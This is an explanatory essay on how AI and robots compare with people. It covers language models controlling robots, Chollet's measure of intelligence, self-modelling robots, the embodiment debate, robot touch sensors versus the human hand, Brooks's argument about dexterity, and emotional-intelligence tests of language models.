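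The comparison exaggerates the model's lead over people in general, because the human teams were beginners and had only a day. The comparison is still good evidence that general ability carries over to some robotics work. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and the gains came from general improvements. But the gains were mostly in software engineering, which language models already did well.

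### How much of the work the model does

Anthropic ran a broader test in which the same models controlled robots in different ways. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, compared twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation:

| What the language model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Controlled the motors of a four-legged robot directly | Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
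| Wrote a program to control the joints | The best programs balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds; no model got a fallen humanoid to stand |
| Gave directions to a ready-made walking policy | Best score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Chose each movement of a robot arm in a kitchen | Completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts |
| Supervised a trained policy for the arm | Far better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone |

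The models did best when other software handled the fine movements. Even the poor results for legged robots overstate the models' ability, because the simulator paused while the model chose its next movement. Keeping such a robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would need to be 200 to 400 times faster.

In the supervised arm, the trained policy, MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model made the results worse. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, worsened them more than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overruled MolmoAct too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A capable language model seems most useful on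 tasks outside the robot's training, provided it doesn't override the trained policy on familiar ones.

If abstract reasoning were the main limit, giving the models more time to reason should have helped. It made little difference in most of the tests, and some newer models got worse on simple control problems. But Mythos Preview's score on the navigation tasks ranged from 40 to 54 depending on how much it reasoned, and GPT-5.4 also benefited in the walking tests.

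Berman and colleagues also tested several models on a physical four-legged robot. One model classified a trash can ahead as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark on the camera image. The robot walked straight into the can and dragged it along with one leg. Another model, searching for a table, detected its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. None of the models completed a loop of the office corridors. They missed turns or wrongly inferred that the robot had gone round a corner.

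The models made these mistakes by losing track of where the robot was, not by failing at delicate movements or difficult reasoning. People keep track of where they are so easily that they rarely count it as intelligence, much as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

### Is the model or its interface the limit?

A person would also struggle to load a dishwasher by typing coordinates and waiting several seconds to see what happened. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to the interface, meaning the commands a model can give and the information it gets back.

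Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robot models, tested this by changing the controls while keeping the same model. Astra had to use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, the arms repeatedly had to stop and wait for the AI's next response. The modified controls let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 per attempt to $12.72.

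Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten attempts for each set of controls. If the controls had made no difference and five of the 20 attempts were going to fail anyway, the chance that all five would be among the ten with the original controls is about 1.6%. The saving is even larger per completed job, because half the attempts with the original controls failed. Each success with them cost about $329, 26 times as much as with the new ones. A similar effect appears without a robot in Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, where the same model did much better with software that preserved its earlier work.

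Small additions can help a model a great deal if they supply the right information. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at any point and its distance. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading of the robot's heading in degrees improved navigation for every model. Coloured depth maps also contained plenty of spatial information but hardly helped, apparently because a few precise facts were more useful to the models than another picture.

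But changing the model can make just as much difference as changing the interface, so the interface can't be the whole explanation. On another Robocurve task, putting a block in a bowl, the success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Either the model or the interface can hold back the whole system. A low score for a language model in a robot is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless the testers have tried better interfaces. A high score is evidence about the whole system, including any balance controller or trained policy that did part of the work.

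For a while, GPT-6 Astra led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Astra excelled at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but had trouble with tasks that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precision but worse when the meaning of the task changed. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that a couple more precision tasks could have changed the winner.

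This is some of the best evidence that general intelligence and robot skill don't always go together, because each kind of system beat the other at something. If a single ability determined both, the same kind of system should have done better on both the tiles and the tubes.

Speed is another reason to keep them separate for now. Physical Intelligence's first robot model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 0.073 seconds to produce one second of movement. Astra probably has trillions of parameters, and it pauses for seconds before each movement. Claude Opus 5 worked out that it had to remove a piece of paper covering a bowl before it could put a block inside, but it took seven minutes to do the task, compared with seven seconds for a specialised robot model.

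Researchers disagree about how long this will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton University doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board. If the internet connection failed, the robot would still need a small model of its own. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, agrees that dedicated systems still perform much better, but he thinks how fast the ability could spread matters more. A language model that can operate unfamiliar machines needs no new training or hardware for each one, so a software update could give many existing robots a far more capable controller.

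On present evidence, a model's high score on abstract problems is a fairly good reason to expect that it can write a robot's software and plan its work, but a poor reason to expect that the robot can do physical tasks such as picking up a plate.

### From a clever robot to general intelligence

The reverse inference treats a robot that does something impressive in a laboratory as an early version of a generally intelligent machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this reasoning for decades. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called it the first-step fallacy, a name the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given it in the 1960s.

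A machine's early success at some small part of what an intelligent being does provides no evidence of a continuous path from there to full intelligence. People assume that such a path exists, so they count any improvement, however small, as progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it can't reach it by climbing.

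Dreyfus was thinking of programs from around 1970 that could discuss and rearrange blocks in tiny artificial worlds. Researchers expected to extend them gradually to the real world, but got stuck on common sense, the huge body of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. A program that had complete information about its blocks still had no information about water spilling from an overturned glass, and adding more blocks wouldn't have supplied it.

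Some first steps do lead to the larger goal. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and a critic who said it proved nothing about crossing the Atlantic would soon have looked mistaken. Language models can now answer many of the everyday questions that the early programs could not, so the obstacle Dreyfus described wasn't permanent. But engineers overcame it with a very different method, and improving the old block programs would not have been enough.

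The reasoning is fallacious, but the conclusion may still be true. A laboratory success is better evidence if the same method keeps working on harder and more varied tasks without a new program for each one.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet offers a way to check whether that is happening. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. For a single task, his formula has roughly this form:

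intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system has already seen. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it receives while learning. The full definition averages this over many tasks and ways of learning them.

Suppose two robots each open 95% of the jars in a test. One practised on those jars for a thousand hours, and the other practised for five minutes on different jars. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is much more intelligent, unless it started with far more knowledge about jars.

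That condition is hard to check. Generalist's robot can attempt a task after a demonstration of a few seconds, but it also relies on half a million hours of the company's earlier recordings, so it learns less efficiently than the short demonstration suggests. People start with an advantage too, because they inherit a brain and hands that evolution shaped for grasping, and nobody knows how many hours of practice that is worth. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing two robots with similar training than for deciding exactly how a robot compares with a person.

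One test by Berman and colleagues helps in judging how much a system has learned from practice. Models had to plan a robot's entire route through an L-shaped corridor from a map, without seeing anything on the way. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer and harder course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even with twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan routes in general.

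Chollet created the ARC tests to measure this kind of learning, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a machine can now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. In 2024 he also proposed a stricter test, writing that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If physical tasks are included, AI does not yet pass this test, because putting a dish in a rack is still easy for people and hard for AI.

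### Robots that model their own bodies

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, builds robots that learn models of their own bodies, which he considers a step towards self-awareness. With robots like these, people are tempted to make the inference Dreyfus warned about.

He published an early version in 2006 with Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov. A four-legged robot started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models that could explain the result. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, so that each test would rule out as many models as possible. It eventually used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

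In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson did something similar with a robot arm and a neural network. The arm made a thousand random movements, and the network learned to predict where each movement would take the arm. After about 35 hours of training, its predictions were accurate to within about four centimetres. The arm could then use this model of itself to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position along the way, and 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone. It could also use the model to write with a marker.

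A 2022 experiment by Boyuan Chen, Kwiatkowski, Carl Vondrick and Lipson modelled the whole shape of an arm. Five cameras watched it move at random for about three hours. A network then learned to answer one kind of question:

f(x, q) = does any part of the body occupy point x when the joints are at angles q?

The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace, enough to plan movements around obstacles. A robot with such a model can also detect damage, because its body stops matching the model's predictions.

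These experiments measured how well a robot predicts its own shape and movement, and how useful those predictions are. By Chollet's standard, they show a real but narrow gain. The arm learned about its body once and used that knowledge for more than one task, so each new task required less experience. But the tasks were all movements of a single arm, and its model of its body would not help it learn chess or understand a joke.

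Calling the model "self-awareness" is a much stronger claim. A self-aware person can recognise thoughts and memories as their own, wonder whether they are mistaken, and imagine how they look to someone else. The function f has none of these abilities. If the researchers trained the same network on recordings of a neighbouring arm, it would model that arm just as well. It is a model of the robot's "self" only in the sense that engineers use it to control the body it describes.

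People can also be self-aware without having a correct body model. Many people who lose an arm continue to feel it, sometimes for years. Their brain's model of the body is wrong, but they know who they are and that the arm is gone.

Lipson's best reply is that human self-awareness probably didn't appear all at once. An animal that can simulate its body can choose better movements, and a brain that simulates more and more of itself might eventually represent its own thoughts. This is a reasonable hypothesis about evolution, but the later steps need evidence. A robot that could predict when its own judgement would fail, and use that prediction in situations far from its training, would be much better evidence than one with a more accurate model of its body.

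### Does general intelligence need a body?

Some roboticists think language models can't reach general intelligence without bodies. New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* presents their case. Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich points out that brains have always developed in bodies that had to survive in the world. Cecilia Laschi, who builds soft robots inspired by the octopus, adds that bodies do some of the work people attribute to brains. For example, a human knee gives a little on uneven ground, so the brain doesn't have to calculate every adjustment.

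Laschi's example is convincing about walking, but it doesn't show that algebra requires a body. Pfeifer's point concerns how intelligence arose in animals, and there may be other routes to it, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

A better argument for their side is that people learn by acting. Giulio Sandini of the University of Genoa says a machine with human-like intelligence must be able to acquire its own experiences. Someone who has held, dropped, bruised and cut apples knows many things about them that nobody bothers to write down. Acting also helps separate causes from coincidences, since a child who pushes a cup off a table finds out what the push does. A system that has only read about cups may have gaps in its knowledge that go unnoticed until it encounters an unusual one. The models that dragged a trash can around and charged at a reflection seem to have such gaps.

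The philosopher David Chalmers takes the other side in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that a being without any senses could still think, for instance about mathematics, so a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models can't think. There is also evidence from people. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk but usually have normal intelligence. People who have been blind from birth can learn much about how colours relate to one another from conversation alone.

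Supporters of embodiment can fairly reply that these people have other senses and have lived among physical things all their lives. Nobody has raised a child on text alone, but language models come closer to that experiment than any person could, and their recent results have weakened the strongest claims that intelligence needs a body. New Atlas, for example, relied partly on an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on complex problems. That study is much weaker evidence of a general limit now that a model without a body can score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, at least with software that lets it reuse its earlier work.

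ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that a system can act without having a body. A player must try things and observe the consequences, as Sandini's argument requires, but the game takes place entirely on a screen. A language model can therefore get some of the benefits of experience from software, though it won't learn physical details such as how a wet plate slips.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If general intelligence includes being able to load a dishwasher, a machine without a body can't demonstrate it. If it means solving unfamiliar problems through words and symbols, a body looks increasingly unnecessary. It is still unclear whether physical experience also improves thinking about other things. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, replacing some of one model's text with a large amount of robot experience, and comparing them on unfamiliar problems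 that don't involve physical objects. If the model with robot experience did clearly better, that would support embodiment much more strongly than another example of a machine failing to load a dishwasher.

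## Whether machines sense more than people do

Machines most obviously beat people at being "sensitive" in the word's first meaning, detecting physical signals. A phone, for example, can measure a magnetic field that nobody can feel. Whether robots are more sensitive overall depends on which signals count and what the robot can do with them. A person holding a wet plate can feel it start to slip and tighten their grip before it falls. To do the same, a robot needs sensors that detect the slip as well as software that responds to it.

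### How to compare a sensor with a sense

Six measures cover most comparisons:

- **Smallest detectable signal:** how faint a sound, light or force can be before the sensor misses it.
- **Spatial resolution:** how close together two points can be and still register as two.
- **Range:** which wavelengths, frequencies or strengths the sensor can detect.
- **Response time:** how soon a change in the signal shows up in the reading.
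- **Area covered:** a fingertip, a hand or a whole body.
- **Durability:** how much use the sensor survives.

A kitchen scale can detect a one-gram difference between two peaches, which few people could feel. But it can't detect which peach is ripe, so it would be odd to say it has a better sense of touch. Designers also accept worse performance on one measure to improve another. A touch sensor that takes 60 pictures a second can't properly record vibrations faster than 30 cycles a second, however sharp the pictures are, because it needs at least two pictures for each cycle.

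### Sight, hearing and smell

Cameras can detect wavelengths that people can't see. Human vision covers about 380 to 700 nanometres, while thermal cameras detect the much longer infrared waves that warm bodies give off, so they can find a person in the dark. But eyes can see finer detail than some robot cameras. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found that people looking straight at a black-and-white pattern could see detail of up to 94 pixels per degree on average. A robot camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 90-degree view has about 21. A telephoto lens could give the camera finer resolution than the eye, but would narrow its view. The camera has the same resolution across its whole image, whereas human vision is sharp only in a small central area. People compensate by moving their eyes about three times a second, according to the biomedical engineer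 Gerald Loeb in the World Economic Forum's *If robots had a brain*.

Microphones can also detect a wider range of pitches than human ears. A young person hears from about 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second, and an ultrasonic microphone can pick up the higher-pitched hiss of a gas leak. Following one voice at a noisy party is a different problem, because the microphone picks up the voice well and the hard part is separating it from the other sounds.

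Electronic noses can be very fast. *High-speed odor sensing using miniaturized electronic nose* (Dennler et al., 2024) describes one that could follow odours switching up to 60 times a second, better than mice had done. But people have about 400 types of smell receptor, far more than the number of different sensors in a typical electronic nose, so the device's speed doesn't make it better than a person at recognising smells such as spoiled milk.

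### What a hand can feel

Touch is the sense that matters most for handling objects, and the one in which robots have most to catch up. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, review the evidence on how many nerve fibres carry touch signals from the skin. The best estimate for the palm side of one hand, from a 1979 study by Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo, is about 17,000. There are four main types:

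| Type of fibre | Share of the hand's touch fibres | Fibres per cm² at the fingertip | Fibres per cm² in the palm | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting type I | 43% | 141 | 25 | Movement on the skin, including the start of a slip |
| Slowly adapting type I | 25% | 70 | 10 | Steady pressure, edges and texture |
| Slowly adapting type II | 19% | About 12 | About 12 | Stretching of the skin |
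| Fast-adapting type II | Up to 13% | About 25 | About 10 | Rapid vibration, even some distance away |

These figures are for young adults. Across the whole body, the number of touch fibres falls by 5–8% per decade. If the loss compounds, people in their seventies have lost about a quarter to a third of the fibres they had in their twenties, so the age of the comparison group matters here too.

One fibre usually connects to many sensing structures in the skin, so the 17,000 fibres are not 17,000 receptors, although people often describe them that way. A single fast-adapting type I fibre serves around 40 structures, and the hand has more than 155,000 structures of that kind alone. A company could therefore claim that the same robot hand has more sensors than a human hand, or far fewer, depending on whether it counts the human hand's fibres or its sensing structures.

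More sensors don't always help. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* reports that for both kinds of type I touch fibre, extra density adds information only up to a saturation point, which depends on the feature of the touch being measured. For the vibration-detecting type II fibres, the information hardly changed with density.

The smallest thing a fingertip can feel also depends on the test. If a tester presses two points against a still fingertip, people need them to be about 3 or 4 millimetres apart to feel two instead of one. A moving finger can detect much smaller features. KTH's *Potential for touch screens found at your fingertips* describes a 2013 experiment in which Swedish researchers made 16 surfaces with the same chemistry but different sizes of wrinkle, along with two smooth ones. Participants ran an index finger across pairs of surfaces and rated how similar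 they felt. The smallest pattern they could tell from a smooth surface had ridges 13 nanometres high, about the size of a very large molecule, and 760 nanometres apart.

No one feels those ridges one by one. A finger moving at speed v over ridges a distance λ apart meets them at a frequency of

f = v/λ.

A finger moving at 10 centimetres a second across ridges 0.2 millimetres apart produces 500 vibrations a second, which the hand's vibration detectors can follow. Ridges 760 nanometres apart would produce about 130,000, far too fast for those detectors. The participants were probably feeling a change in friction, and the researchers found that friction was important to how alike the surfaces felt. So the 13-nanometre result shows that a person can detect an extremely fine texture, but not that the finger could map its shape.

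### Two ways to build a sense of touch

One successful design turns touch into vision. Micah Johnson and Edward Adelson developed the idea at MIT under the name GelSight, and it works as follows:

1. A soft, clear gel pad with a thin reflective coating forms the robot's fingertip.
2. When the pad presses against an object, such as a coin, the coating takes on the shape of the coin's surface.
3. Small lights of different colours shine on the back of the coating from different sides, so a slope that faces the red light looks redder.
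4. A camera behind the gel takes a picture.
5. Software converts the colour of each pixel into a slope. Engineers calibrate it beforehand by pressing a ball of known size into the gel.
6. The software adds up the slopes to get a height map. If a pixel covers 0.05 millimetres and the slope there is 0.1, the height changes by 0.005 millimetres from one side of the pixel to the other.

Many versions also have dots on the gel. If the dots shift sideways together, something is pulling on the fingertip, and if some start to spring back, the object may be slipping.

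This method gives excellent spatial resolution, and it lets engineers reuse software developed for ordinary images. But the camera and lights take up space, which makes it hard to cover a slim finger or a palm. The gel wears out, while human skin repairs itself. A camera taking 60 pictures a second would also miss the vibrations of about 200 a second to which type II fibres are especially sensitive.

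Electronic skins are thinner and can cover more of a robot. A capacitive skin has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Its capacitance, which is the amount of charge it stores per volt, is

C = εA/d,

where A is the area of overlap, d is the gap and ε depends on the insulator. A finger pressing on the skin narrows the gap, and if it shrinks by 10%, the capacitance rises by about 11%. Engineers usually arrange the conductors in rows and columns and measure every crossing, so 16 rows and 16 columns give 256 sensing points with only 32 wires.

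A resistive skin uses a material whose electrical resistance changes when something presses or stretches it. Stretching a soft conductor by 10% makes it longer and thinner, which raises its resistance by about 21% if its volume stays the same. Hardman, Thuruthel and Iida (2025) used a related method in *Multimodal information structuring with single-layer soft skins and high-density electrical impedance tomography*. They made a hand-shaped skin from a single layer of conductive gel, with 32 electrodes at the wrist. The system passes a small current between two electrodes and measures the voltage between two others, then repeats this with other combinations. A press, a hot object or a cut each changes the pattern of voltages, and software learns to tell them apart. (Whether a signal of damage could ever amount to pain is a separate question.)

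The University of Cambridge said that this skin detects signals from over 860,000 pathways. The figure matches the number of ways to choose two electrodes for the current and two for the voltage, in order, from 32:

32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040.

But most of these measurements overlap. If the skin behaves like an ordinary electrical network, 32 electrodes can provide no more than 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 independent readings at one moment and one frequency of current. The extra measurements can reduce noise, but they don't make the skin 50 times as sensitive as a human hand with 17,000 nerve fibres. The skin is still a clever way to cover a hand with few wires.

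### The hand and its rivals

The table compares the human hand with four recent robot sensors. *Digitizing Touch with an Artificial Multimodal Fingertip* (Lambeta and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, Meta's Digit 360. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) presents the F-TAC Hand, built by Zhao and colleagues. The figures for robots come from their developers.

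| Hand or sensor | Area covered | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand | The whole hand | Two points 3–4 mm apart on a still fingertip; ridges 13 nm high under a moving one; a force of about 0.7 millinewtons |
| Digit 360 (2024) | One fingertip | Details 0.007 mm across; a force of about 1 millinewton; up to 10,000 vibrations a second |
| F-TAC Hand (2025) | 70% of a robot hand | Details 0.1 mm across |
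| Single-layer gel skin (2025) | A whole hand | Pressure, heat, cuts and several touches at once |
| Figure 03 humanoid (2025) | Fingertips | A force of about 30 millinewtons, the weight of three grams |

The best artificial fingertips detect much finer spatial detail than human ones. Digit 360 can resolve details several hundred times smaller than the gap a person needs to feel two separate points. It is about as good as a person at detecting a faint force, and it responds to much faster vibrations than a person can feel. The fingertips on Figure's humanoid are less sensitive to force. The smallest force they can detect is three grams, about 40 times what a human fingertip needs, though that is sensitive enough for picking up a cup.

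No sensor in the table beats the human hand on every measure. The gel skin covers a whole hand but can't match the fine detail of Digit 360, which covers only a fingertip. The human hand combines sensitive fingertips with a less sensitive palm, and it withstands decades of chores like scrubbing pans. Robot hands have trouble with durability, and Brooks says in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that no one has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

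### Detecting a slip and stopping it

A sensor reading helps only if the robot can act on it. Loeb, who ran a touch-sensor company, argued more than a decade ago that replacing eyes with cameras and ears with microphones had been relatively easy, but understanding what they picked up had been much harder. He expected touch to be harder still. A camera can record a whole scene at once, but a robot has to squeeze an object to find out whether it is soft and rub it to find out whether it is rough. What the robot learns therefore depends on how it decides to touch the object.

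Loeb's examples show that good cameras existed long before good machine vision, and something similar may be happening with touch. But software for speech and images has improved greatly since he wrote, so the examples are no longer evidence that interpretation must lag behind sensing.

Experiments on people show how much difference touch makes. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (2025), Ung, Magnotti and colleagues asked 11 healthy adults to move small metal pegs between a tray and two rows of holes, each only half a millimetre wider than the peg. A surgeon then numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand. Afterwards the participants couldn't distinguish two points 15 millimetres apart, but they could move their fingers as well as before.

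With numb fingers, the participants all still completed the task, but they took significantly longer and used different amounts of force. Injections of salt water didn't have the same effects, so the needle didn't cause them. In the first five people, who had the less skilled hand numbed, the eyes normally moved about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand when placing pegs. Numbing reduced this lead to 73 milliseconds. They also watched the hand more closely, even when it was empty.

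Vision can replace some of what touch provides, but people then act more slowly. It helps less when something happens suddenly or out of sight. In an older experiment, people held an object that pulled on their fingers unpredictably while they couldn't see their hand. When their thumb and finger were numb, they were much slower to tighten their grip and often didn't tighten it at all.

Zhao and colleagues ran 600 trials on a physical robot hand, the F-TAC Hand, and found that it did significantly better at complex grasping tasks when its software could use touch than when it couldn't. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.01% of the time. This is good evidence that touch helped that robot, but it doesn't show that the benefit was large. The team had also designed the hand around touch. A robot designed from the start to rely on cameras might need touch less, as Physical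 Intelligence's successes with socks and keys suggest.

### Rodney Brooks's argument

In September 2025, Brooks published an essay arguing that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. He criticized Figure and Tesla, which had both said they would train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks objected that these videos lack the right kind of data, whereas the general dispute over robot training data is partly about how much is needed.

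He starts with the three great successes of learning from huge datasets: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In his account, none learned from completely raw data. Speech systems processed sound with methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices understandable. Image systems used networks modelled on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models use writing, which people invented to store and send language. In each case, engineers already knew how to record the signal and which parts of it mattered.

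Nobody has yet developed a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on this information. He describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She normally takes seven seconds, but with numb fingertips she drops one match, fumbles with another and takes four times as long. Brooks writes that it is "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity without measuring touch.

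Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy maps what the robot senses directly to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Someone lighting a match already plans to strike it, and feeling it bend only changes how hard they press.

The first step is the weakest, because earlier systems could benefit from carefully prepared data without later ones needing it. Many newer image models have dropped most of the structure borrowed from animal brains and still learn well, given enough pictures. Brooks can reply that those pictures contain the information the model needs, while a video of a hand doesn't show how hard it is squeezing. That point is stronger and doesn't depend on the history of speech recognition.

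The match videos support him less than they first appear to, because the woman did light the match. Ung and colleagues' participants also placed their pegs. A robot that could do delicate jobs at a quarter of human speed would be faster than many of today's robots. However, these people had lost their sense of touch for only an hour or so, after a lifetime of learning with it, and they could still feel forces through their muscles. The experiments therefore show that an expert can manage without fingertip sensation, but not that a beginner could learn without it.

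### The replies

Brooks's essay caused an uproar among roboticists. According to Deccan Herald, Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, wrote that at least a dozen people had asked him whether he agreed with it, and that he didn't. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said Brooks made many good points but was wrong to think that general-purpose robots need human-level dexterity to be worth having.

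Velagapudi's reply is about usefulness, so it could be right even if Brooks is right about dexterity. Robots that fold towels for a laundry already do useful work without anything like a human sense of touch. But the reply doesn't support the claim that robots will match human hands. Both also have a commercial interest in the question, since Velagapudi's company makes humanoids and Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

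Other researchers answered more directly that developers can add the missing data. They accept Brooks's main premise and dispute only how long the problem will last. Developers can put touch sensors on a robot's hands, or use the joint forces recorded while a person teleoperates it. Deccan Herald notes that it isn't clear whether this would be cheap enough. Brooks himself praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached to it. The robot hand has touch sensors and copies the person's finger movements, and the person feels some of the forces on its joints.

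Figure seems to have accepted it too. Two weeks after the essay, it introduced Figure 03, the humanoid with touch sensors in its fingertips. In January 2026 it showed the robot using touch and palm cameras to take a single pill from a box, unscrew a bottle cap and push five millilitres out of a syringe. These tasks are much more like lighting a match than folding a towel is. But they were company demonstrations, and Figure didn't publish a comparison with the touch sensors switched off, so they don't show how much touch contributed.

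Two other results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. His essay uses Holson's fifteen challenges as examples of what robot hands can't do in any general way. (Brooks discloses that Holson works with him at Robust.AI.) Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no sense of touch, completed most of the challenges within months, though not reliably. Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes when their policy had trained first on recordings of people, so such recordings do teach a robot something useful about chores.

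Neither result settles the matter. Physical Intelligence's robots learned largely from people controlling robots, so they didn't test learning from video of human hands. Figure's chores involved toys, towels and bedding, and Holson had already pointed out that a robot can fold towels without any feeling in its fingers because it can see whether it has hold of the cloth. The best test would compare two copies of the same robot, only one of which receives touch data, on a job where the important forces can't be seen, such as lighting a match. A robot without touch that could reliably light one in half a minute would match a person with numb fingertips, and one that took seven seconds would show that Brooks was wrong.

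## Whether robots can read emotions and have feelings

A care robot with a good touch sensor can measure how tightly it is holding a patient's hand. It needs a different ability to notice that the patient is frightened, and another to comfort her. A robot could have both of these abilities without feeling anything itself. People can also have some of these abilities or feelings without others. A swindler may read a victim's fears accurately and soothe them without caring, and a newborn baby can be in pain without understanding anyone else's feelings.

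Each ability therefore needs its own evidence. People can say whether a machine read their emotions correctly and whether its response helped. Showing whether the machine has feelings would require both a theory of what produces feelings and an examination of how the machine works internally.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional understanding. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

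| Test | What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Choose the emotion that someone in a very short story most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions from a longer description of someone's thoughts, urges and bodily reactions | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful ways to think about a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
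| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

Memorised answers probably don't explain the models' lead. The questions for the first three tests are available online, so the models may have trained on them, but copyright protects the GECo Regulation questions and the lead was at least as large there. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests. When 467 people took both versions, the new ones were about as hard overall, but the two versions of an individual test could differ a lot in difficulty. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of the STEM and 69% on the original.

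The human scores may not represent people in general, since four of the five came from samples of students or of students and university staff. The "correct" answers also come from experts or psychological theories. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before an important meeting. Only one of five responses counts as correct, based on a theory of conflict management, so a kind person who disagrees with the theory gets no credit. An average of 45% therefore doesn't mean that people mishandle upset colleagues more than half the time.

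The main objection is that a written test gives the test-taker the relevant facts, leaves out the rest, and lists the right answer among the options. In a real conversation, the listener may have to notice that someone says "I'm fine" in a tight voice while looking at the floor. The GECo has a separate part on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues like these, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it. They say that software now matches people at recognising emotions from video and sound, but the article they cite for this is from 2018.

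A later comparison by Damien Dupré and colleagues (2020) was less favourable. Eight commercial programs recognised between 48% and 62% of the expressions in 937 videos of faces, and people did better. The two best programs came close to people on posed expressions, but the programs did worse on spontaneous ones. Software has improved since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do in 2026. The difference between posed and spontaneous faces is more likely to last, because it comes partly from the faces themselves. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in 2019 that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A robot that recognises scowls correctly can therefore still misjudge whether someone is angry.

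A harder and fairer test would use a method that the psychologist William Ickes developed for people. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording, pausing it to write down any particular thought or feeling they remember having at that moment. Other people watch the recording and try to guess those thoughts and feelings. Even friends usually earn well under half of the available points, so a robot wouldn't need a near-perfect score to match them.

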